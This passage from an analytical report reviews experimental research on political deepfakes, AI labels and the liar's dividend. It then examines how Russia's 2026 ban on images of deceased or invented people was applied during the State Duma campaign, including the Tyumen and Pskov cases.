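A rule aimed at images and voices requires some reason to treat them as worse than text. To look for one, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with an actor and industry partners to make fake videos of invented political scandals. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, they compared these videos with the same kind of false claim in text and audio.

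The videos deceived about as many participants (42%) as the audio (44%) and the text (42%), according to the blog post *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* The videos also lowered opinions of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU, describes the sample as representative of the American public and likens the damage to that of an ordinary attack ad.

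Convincing over 40% of people of an invented scandal is alarming, but on these figures a false headline is just as dangerous as a fake video. The result may be out of date. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 but was circulating by 2021, so its videos are much older than Sora 2 or Veo 3. If visible flaws made viewers doubt some of them, today's videos could deceive more people than text does.

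A deepfake can also do harm without deceiving anyone. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which researchers questioned the same people in three waves. The fakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who didn't believe them, and fact-checks did not repair the damage, though most of it faded within a week. If that holds in real campaigns, a fake released in July would do little harm by September, but one released two days before the vote could still affect the result. This favours concentrating restrictions on the last days, as Brazil does, over applying them equally throughout the campaign.

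None of these experiments tracked how people voted. They also ensured that participants saw the fake, which real campaigns cannot do. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the synthetic images in that campaign came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences. The study warns that a few plausible fabrications at a tense moment would be more dangerous than many crude ones. Even so, a drop in a politician's rating among people who were made to view a fake is weak evidence that fakes change election results.

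### What labels do

The wording of a label affects how well it works. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed social media posts to 7,579 Americans. The posts contained AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of several labels. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

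Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a label that called the content manipulated. The largest reduction, 0.34, came in the second experiment from a label saying that the image was made by AI and could mislead people.

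The plain label, which is close to what Latvia and the EU require, had little effect on whether people said they would share or "like" the post. Few campaigns would choose to say that their own advertisement might mislead people, so the stronger wording would probably have to come from a regulator or a platform.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether deepfakes still influence people who have been warned about them. In the first experiment, 75 Americans were warned that they would see a deepfake, then watched an invented local official, John Carter, apparently admit to a bribe. Another 100 people watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the confession. The warned group still rated Carter guiltier, by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. In that group, 53.3% judged him guilty because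 of the video, compared with 12.0% of those who couldn't hear the confession.

Two more experiments, with 275 Americans and 223 Britons, added groups who received no warning or who watched a genuine video of an actor reading the same script. The third replaced the official with a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The table shows the share of viewers who judged the person guilty because of the video.

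| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning about this video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, genuine | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the second experiment, 10.4% of people who could not hear the official's confession thought him guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half the deepfake's effect. Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

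In the first experiment, 52 of the warned viewers said they believed the video was fake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a less worrying explanation. Carter doesn't exist, and the participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. They may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty within the story even though viewers know it is fiction. Voters know much more about a real politician, who can also reply.

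A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each in Britain. All participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video. Viewers given a deepfake warning thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than the control group did. After allowing for the other factors tested, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in viewers' guilt scores in the first experiment and 6% in the second.

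In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The voiceover and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. The account named no other suspect, so the accusation was the only way to complete it. In an election, the accused politician would offer another version of events, which might make a warning more effective than it was here. But this warning appeared alone on screen for at least five seconds before the video began, and a small notice in the corner of a leaflet will do less.

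Labels may not weaken content that persuades by argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them did not reduce the effect. This makes sense because the strength of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

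This result is relevant to Zhirinovsky's synthesised voice. A label could correct listeners who thought the party had found an old recording, but it probably wouldn't remove the appeal of hearing a case they already like in a familiar voice.

### Openly artificial people

None of the experiments described here tested an invented supporter whom the campaign openly presented as artificial. Russia's ban covers such figures, and the Chelyabinsk dispute was about them. Tests of whether people can detect fakes have little bearing on the Chelyabinsk leaflet, which was openly a drawing.

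Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) interviews Scott Brennen of New York University about the nearest political study. His team showed people advertisements for imaginary county candidates with the AI label required in Michigan, the one required in Florida, or no label, then asked them to rate the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness. As the headline indicates, a label may hurt the candidate who has to display it. If so, a labelling rule would discourage some AI images without banning them, but it would penalise harmless images as well as misleading ones.

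*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a study in which people in the United States and Britain were asked to imagine that either a human campaigner or an openly artificial chatbot had contacted them on behalf of a campaign they disagreed with. This tests how voters feel about hearing from a machine, which is quite different from how an AI-generated picture of a smiling family on a leaflet affects them.

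So neither supporters nor opponents of the ban have direct evidence here on whether openly invented people mislead voters. Researchers could test this cheaply by printing the same leaflet with real supporters, a realistic invented family, a poster-style drawing or no people, and asking readers how many local people they thought backed the party. If the drawing had no more effect than the version without people, the argument for banning such drawings as manipulation would be weak.

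### Doubt about genuine recordings

People who learn that fakes exist may start to doubt authentic recordings, and politicians can benefit by dismissing true evidence as fake. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched one of four real scandals. Some then saw the politician's false denial, while others saw no response. After written reports, denials stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and denials blaming political opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the denials reduced the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

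The tactic mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a benefit. That test used a denial that blamed opponents, in an experiment run just after the 2022 American elections. The denials also did not reduce general trust in the media.

These findings count against the Russian ban on playing a genuine recording of a rival without his consent. If Schiff and colleagues are right, the ban takes away the evidence that a politician finds hardest to dismiss and leaves written claims, which he can most easily call a lie. But they collected their data in 2021 and 2022, and video may lose some of this advantage as voters see more convincing fakes.

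More recent studies suggest that this is already happening to some extent. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers mistook 36% of the real clips for AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI-made image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. People who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but could not assign what readers believed about them, so some of these readers may have suspected the photograph because they already distrusted the outlet.

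Warnings can also reduce trust in genuine videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that the official's genuine confession was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The drop for the influencer was too small to distinguish from chance. The general warning about deepfakes made viewers less sure of the official's guilt without making them more likely to think the video was fake, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. Election authorities who warn the public about deepfakes may also weaken trust in genuine recordings.

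False labels are therefore a drawback of any labelling scheme, and a partisan official could apply one deliberately. The image rule avoids this problem, but it also keeps many authentic recordings out of campaigns.

### How far the results apply to Russia

The participants in these experiments were mostly American, British or Dutch. The results on images and silent video are the most likely to apply to Russians, since noticing an odd shadow or a badly drawn hand doesn't depend much on nationality. The results on voices are less certain to apply. When Spearing and colleagues gave their fake witness an Indian accent, British participants were less likely to think the video was a deepfake than when she had a British accent. Perhaps people hear flaws more easily in familiar speech. Tests of cloned English voices may therefore be a poor guide to how well Russians would spot a cloned Russian voice.

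Whether a label works depends on who attaches it. Even in Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, fewer than half of the warned viewers who thought the video was fake gave the warning as a reason. More cited something in the video itself. Russians who distrust the election commissions might ignore an official warning about an opposition video, or even take it as a sign that the video is real. They would have less reason to doubt a label that a party put on its own advertisement, because the label is an admission.

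Political loyalties also differ. Schiff and colleagues studied Democrats and Republicans, who hear constant criticism of each other's politicians. Russian voters get much of their news from state television and choose among parties that mostly support the president. It's hard to say whether these differences would make a false denial more or less effective.

Research on Russian deepfakes describes them but does not test their effect. Shomova (2025), in *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»*, examined more than 100 political examples that circulated on the Russian-language internet since 2020. The most common type was a short video in which an official or well-known commentator appeared to announce alarming news. In one, the mayor of Belgorod, a city near the Ukrainian border, appeared to say the authorities were preparing to evacuate everyone. In another, the former Ukrainian deputy Oleg Tsaryov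 appeared to blame an earthquake in Kamchatka on an American seismic weapon. Both men quickly exposed the fakes, and Tsaryov complained that some people believed such videos even though they were visibly artificial.

Videos like these could frighten people during an election, but they have little in common with a party's leaflets. Shomova also counts openly artificial political clips as deepfakes, because she defines the term mainly by the technology. Analysts she cites found that 89% of Russian-language deepfakes in 2025 concerned politics, the security services or state security. Such a count can show that political fakes are common, but not how many people believed them.

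## How the ban worked in the 2026 State Duma campaign

Journalists reported two uses of the ban during the campaign, one over a photograph of a statue and the other over a cartoon. In neither case had the party tried to pass off a fake as real. Election officials spent much of September warning about deepfakes, but there is no sign that the ban was used against anyone who made them.

### The Lenin monument in Tobolsk

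The KPRF's branch in the Tyumen region had printed 20,000 newspapers for the elections to the State Duma and the regional parliament. A section called "Good deeds" had an item about the monument to Lenin that the party put up in the town of Tobolsk in 2024, with a photograph of the statue. Argumenty Nedeli reports that Gennady Zyuganov, the party's leader, paid for the statue and Communist deputies paid to landscape the square. The party then gave the statue to the town.

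Nikolai Shadrin, a member of the regional election commission, objected to the photograph. Tamara Kazantseva, who leads the party's regional branch, cited Article 1276 of the Civil Code, which lets people reproduce works of art that stand in public places. The argument was weak because the article concerns copyright. It can let a photographer work without the sculptor's permission, but it doesn't govern who may appear in campaign material. According to Kazantseva, Shadrin sent the newspaper to Moscow and was told that the party could not distribute it. The Central Election Commission had sided with the regional commission.

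The party gave in without going to court. Kazantseva said the party knew it would lose, and its central committee advised her not to waste time on a lawsuit. She was probably right, given the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance. Even a win might have come too late to help, as one did in Chelyabinsk.

The new edition replaced the picture of the monument with a photograph of Kazantseva, and the commission did not object. Readers could no longer see the monument that the item was about. Supporters of the ban could still call the change a success, because the edition now showed a living politician instead of a dead one.

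Reprinting the newspapers cost 52,000 roubles, or about $600. The KPRF can afford that, though an independent candidate might struggle to. The party kept the original newspapers and promised to hand them out after the election, which should be lawful because the image rule applies only to campaign material.

It isn't clear that the commission ever made a formal decision. Argumenty Nedeli opens by reporting that the commission found the print run unlawful. But later in the article, the commission says it never officially received the newspaper, and says only that distributing it would have broken the law. Perhaps Shadrin saw a copy and objected before the party filed one. If so, one official's objection, backed by advice from Moscow, was enough to make a party discard 20,000 newspapers.

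The commission told journalists that pictures of dead people are unlawful "in any form, whether a monument or a painting", in Meduza's translation. On that reading, the law would cover a bust in the background of a school photograph as well as a portrait of Stalin.

Kommersant's *Я себя от Ленина чищу* (2026), published on 20 August, said this was apparently the first time the ban on images of dead people had worked in practice. The law was more than three months old by then. There may have been earlier, unreported cases, since a party that changed a leaflet after a phone call would have had little reason to tell a newspaper.

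### The cartoon figures in Pskov

The second case involved the liberal party Yabloko in Pskov, a region bordering Estonia and Latvia. The regional election commission warned the party's local branch about a 15-second campaign video, according to *Агитационный материал «Яблока» нарушает требования закона* (2026), a 2 September report by the Pskov news agency PAI. For about three seconds, the video showed stylised people standing on green grass with placards bearing slogans such as "For peace and freedom!" and "For life without fear".

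The commission accepted that the figures were minimalist cartoons, not photographs of particular citizens or candidates. The first court in the Chelyabinsk case had accepted a similar point as a defence. Under the 2026 law, this point counted against Yabloko because the figures were invented people and no exception covered them.

The commission also thought the graphics could have been made with digital tools or AI. It did not establish which, and did not need to, because the ban covers images made with any information technology. This is the only known case in which a commission raised the possibility of AI.

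This use of the law is much more doubtful than a ban on the Chelyabinsk leaflet would be, because a simple cartoon figure with a placard mostly displays a slogan. Nobody would take it for a real supporter, and it doesn't mislead voters about how many people back the party. Yabloko could presumably have deleted the people and kept the meadow and the placards. It might also have put one of its candidates in the middle and relied on the exception for an unspecified group.

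Still, the commission's reading fits the wording of the ban, which has no exemption for simple drawings. Officials in Pskov had to decide how much a figure must resemble a person for the ban to apply, and they required very little resemblance.

The commission ordered the branch to immediately stop distributing the video in both the Duma and regional elections, and to have it removed or blocked online. If the party kept distributing it, the commission could turn to the police, the courts and Roskomnadzor, the state regulator of media and the internet. PAI, which the regional government co-founded, reports the commission's side and includes no response from Yabloko. There is no sign that the party challenged the order in court.

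By then Yabloko had already lost its national list, on 10 August, after a lawsuit from Rodina, an ultra-nationalist party. No party had lost its place in a Duma election in this way since 1999, according to Mediazona's *Paring the ballot* (2026). Two weeks later a Pskov court also removed Yabloko's list from the regional election after another lawsuit from Rodina, PAI reported. Yabloko still had candidates in single-member districts, so the video could win votes for them.

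On 12 September the same commission declared a leaflet by one of these candidates, Yevgeny Vasilyev, unlawful and referred it to law enforcement. PAI's report gives the decision but not the reason. The leaflet may have had a forbidden image, a faulty imprint or some other defect, so the decision can't count as a third use of the ban.

### How the parties adapted

The KPRF had reason to be careful before the Tyumen objection. On 17 June the Moscow daily Nezavisimaya Gazeta warned, in *КПРФ будет вести интернет-агитацию под протокол* (2026), that posting photographs and videos on the party's social media could become an administrative offence. Checking every picture that dozens of local branches post each day is much harder than having a lawyer review a newspaper before printing it.

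AI does not seem to have transformed official campaigning. Vedomosti's *Почему нейросети не будут массово использовать в агитации накануне выборов* (24 August 2026) predicted that campaigns would not use neural networks on a large scale before the vote, and instead described them as a tool for fighting opponents.

The ban probably contributed to this. It ruled out some of the most obvious uses of an image generator, such as pictures of a smiling family or a grateful patient. A party can photograph its own candidates cheaply, so it gains less from generating them. Anonymous attackers have no such reason to avoid AI. If the ban discouraged AI in signed leaflets but not in anonymous attacks, it had more effect on the less harmful use.

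Other explanations are plausible too. On 1 September Alexander Savenko, the editor of a Pskov news site, described the local campaign as running on inertia, with little colour and no new techniques. His radio programme, published as *«Гонки по вертикали»* (2026), described "old school" printed material and battles between election lawyers. Parties that expect United Russia to win may not spend much on experiments, whatever the law allows. A party with a few thousand roubles left may also choose to spend them on a lawyer rather than a designer when rivals are suing to remove each other from the ballot.

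Separating these explanations would require comparing campaign material from 2026 with material from the 2025 regional elections. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Deepfakes outside official campaign material

Officials had described AI as a weapon of Russia's enemies since early summer. At a forum of election observers in Smolensk in June, Alexander Brod, a member of the president's human rights council, said the West, radical forces and the opposition outside parliament used AI to mislead citizens and disrupt elections. He wanted the law to "curb" it, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *Внедрение ИИ в избирательный процесс и безопасность на выборах обсудили эксперты* (2026).

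In July, Senator Vladimir Dzhabarov said that extremists were moving to more complex forms of interference, including the use of AI, but he thought the organisers of provocations still relied mainly on "foreign agents, extremists and other traitors" (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *В Совфеде рассказали о попытках Запада вмешаться в выборы с помощью ИИ*, 2026). On 10 September, an expert quoted by the Tatarstan news agency called deepfakes the main threat to the openness and legitimacy of the vote (*Эксперт назвал дипфейки главной угрозой для выборов в сентябре*, 2026).

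As voting approached, Ella Pamfilova of the Central Election Commission focused on fake evidence of fraud. On 17 September, the day before polls opened, she warned that an intruder could now alter live video from a polling station to make a person there seem to be doing something else. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Памфилова предупредила о подмене трансляций с участков с помощью ИИ* (2026), she said the commission had already found swapped images and AI-falsified recordings at earlier elections. The newspaper expected deepfakes of voting violations to be the main new method for disrupting the election.

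Two days later she showed journalists the clip of Kanye West and an alien at the polls, and the city broadcaster Moskva 24 described it as a threat in its headline. The clip is a poor example of the danger she had described, because a fake that could discredit an election would show something ordinary, such as an official pushing a stack of ballots into a box.

The fear of fake ballot-stuffing videos is reasonable, because Russians have often learned about ballot-stuffing from video and a convincing fake could spread quickly. But warning about fakes also makes it easier for an official who really did stuff a ballot box to dismiss genuine footage as fake. This matters more now that independent monitoring has become harder. A commission that keeps its own recording of the feed can answer a doctored clip by publishing the original, which would be more convincing than a general warning. The recording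 would also expose the commission if the clip were genuine.

### Which laws reached the makers

On paper, the image rule applies to an anonymous deepfake of a candidate, because a video that urges people to vote against someone is campaign material even if no party admits to making it. Such a video would probably also break the older rules on misleading recordings and campaign funding, and a false recording of a named person can be criminal defamation. But it is hard to find whoever made the video, and the 2026 law doesn't make that any easier.

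A fake video of an official stuffing a ballot box may not be campaign material if it doesn't favour or attack a party, and then the image rule doesn't apply. Russia's "fake news" provision could apply to knowingly false information of public importance, but only if it threatens serious harm, such as mass disorder. Breaking into a video feed to change the picture is a computer crime whether or not the intruder uses AI. If the maker of a clip is abroad, Roskomnadzor can still block it in Russia, though many people may have copied it by then.

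At the same briefing on 19 September, Pamfilova called the danger of AI deepfakes "very high" and said that the authorities had opened 22 criminal cases connected with the elections. RT's report, *Памфилова заявила об опасности производства дипфейков с помощью ИИ на выборах* (2026), does not link any of the cases to deepfakes, so they may concern other offences, such as damaging ballot boxes or forging signatures.

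In both known uses of the image rule, a registered party had produced the material under its own name, so the commission knew whom to contact. None of the reports shows the rule being used to stop an anonymous fake.

### Assessments after the vote

Vedomosti returned to the subject on 19 November, two months after the election, in *Эксперты оценили влияние ИИ на выборы 2026 года* (2026), which reports experts' assessment of AI's influence. According to its subheading, voters had already learned to recognise low-quality AI content.

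That is believable for crude AI video, which Russians had seen a great deal of by September 2026. Few of them would have needed help to recognise the alien as AI-generated. But they may not have been able to recognise good fakes, which fooled many viewers in the detection experiments.

Any assessment made after the vote also has a selection problem, because experts can discuss only the fakes that somebody noticed, and those are disproportionately the unconvincing ones. A cloned voice that fooled everyone in a village chat group would not appear in their sample. To measure influence, researchers would have to show Russian voters real and fake clips from the campaign, then ask what they believed and whether the clips changed their opinion of a candidate.

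The Central Election Commission had published no statistics on AI in campaigning by March, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The 22 criminal cases cover election offences of every kind, so they do not measure the use of AI in campaigning.

### Whether officials treated parties alike

Both known uses of the ban were against parties other than United Russia. Two cases are weak evidence that the election commissions favoured United Russia. If United Russia had produced a third of all the material that broke the image rule, and officials had treated every party the same, there would still be a 44% chance that two cases picked at random would both involve other parties.

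The cases that become public aren't a random sample. The details of the Tyumen dispute are known because Kazantseva talked about it. A United Russia branch that received the same phone call would have had less to gain from complaining about officials, and might have changed the picture without objecting. Nobody knows how many Communist branches removed Lenin from a leaflet before any official saw it.

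Two disputes during the voting concerned other campaign rules. On 19 September Ivan Ulyanchenko, a KPRF candidate for the Duma, found a large portrait of his United Russia rival and a campaign stand inside a building where people were voting in Zelenograd, a district of Moscow. After he complained, somebody covered the portrait and part of the stand with cloth, according to Zelenograd.ru's *Огромную рекламу кандидата от «Единой России» обнаружили прямо в здании с избирательным участком* (2026). In Izhevsk, the capital of the Udmurtia region, a digital billboard showed KPRF material during the voting days. The election commission upheld a complaint and the party faced a penalty, Kommersant's *КПРФ в Удмуртии привлекут за трансляцию баннера на уличном экране в дни выборов* (2026) reported on 23 September.

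One party's display was covered with a cloth and the other party received a penalty, but the two cases are not quite comparable. The first display was an indoor stand and the second a street screen. The Zelenograd report also appeared on the day of the discovery, too early to rule out a later penalty.

Complaints also came from outside United Russia. In Murino, just outside St Petersburg, a municipal deputy from A Just Russia sued to remove a KPRF candidate, Ilshat Nafikov, from the regional election. Piter.tv's *Помощника депутата Госдумы хотят снять с выборов в Мурино из-за листовок* (2026) reports that Nafikov is an assistant to a Duma deputy and that his leaflets invited residents to a meeting connected with the deputy's work. The plaintiff argued that they were really campaign leaflets, because they showed Nafikov's portrait and name in large print and didn't mention the deputy. When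 enforcement depends on complaints, it will fall most heavily on parties whose rivals have lawyers, even if every official is neutral.

Some pressure on candidates never appears in election commission records. In the Irkutsk region, a Yabloko candidate named Kharitonenko had a banner reading "For peace and freedom" at a local market. He had paid for it from his campaign account and notified the election commission. Meduza's *United Russia mayor forces Yabloko party candidate to take down banner* (2026) reports that, according to Kharitonenko, a United Russia mayor phoned business owners and demanded that they take it down. The cartoon figures in Pskov held up the same slogan, so the Pskov commission may have disliked the message more than the drawing. But this could equally be a coincidence, because Yabloko used the slogan throughout its campaign, as Human Rights Watch notes.

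The draws for ballot positions also give some reason to doubt the commissions' neutrality in general. Meduza reports that United Russia drew first place on the Duma ballot and in 21 of the 39 regions electing parliaments, which it calls close to a statistical impossibility if the draws were random. With six parties on each regional ballot, for example, United Russia would on average come first in six or seven regions. This makes it harder to assume good faith where the records are missing, though it doesn't show that anyone misused the image rule.

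Several kinds of record would help:

- the copies of campaign material that every party filed, including United Russia
- all objections under the image rule, including those that officials made by phone
- the Central Election Commission's reply to Tyumen, and any similar advice it gave to other regions
- penalties under Article 5.12, broken down by party and by the rule broken
- requests to Roskomnadzor to block campaign material

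The reply to Tyumen may be the most useful of these. If Moscow told every region that the ban covers monuments, a commission that let a United Russia leaflet show a statue of a dead general ignored an instruction. If it told only Tyumen, commissions elsewhere may have allowed monuments in good faith.

Court records alone won't fully show how the ban worked. For example, a study of rulings like the one Kommersant covered in November would miss the Tyumen newspaper, because the party never sued.
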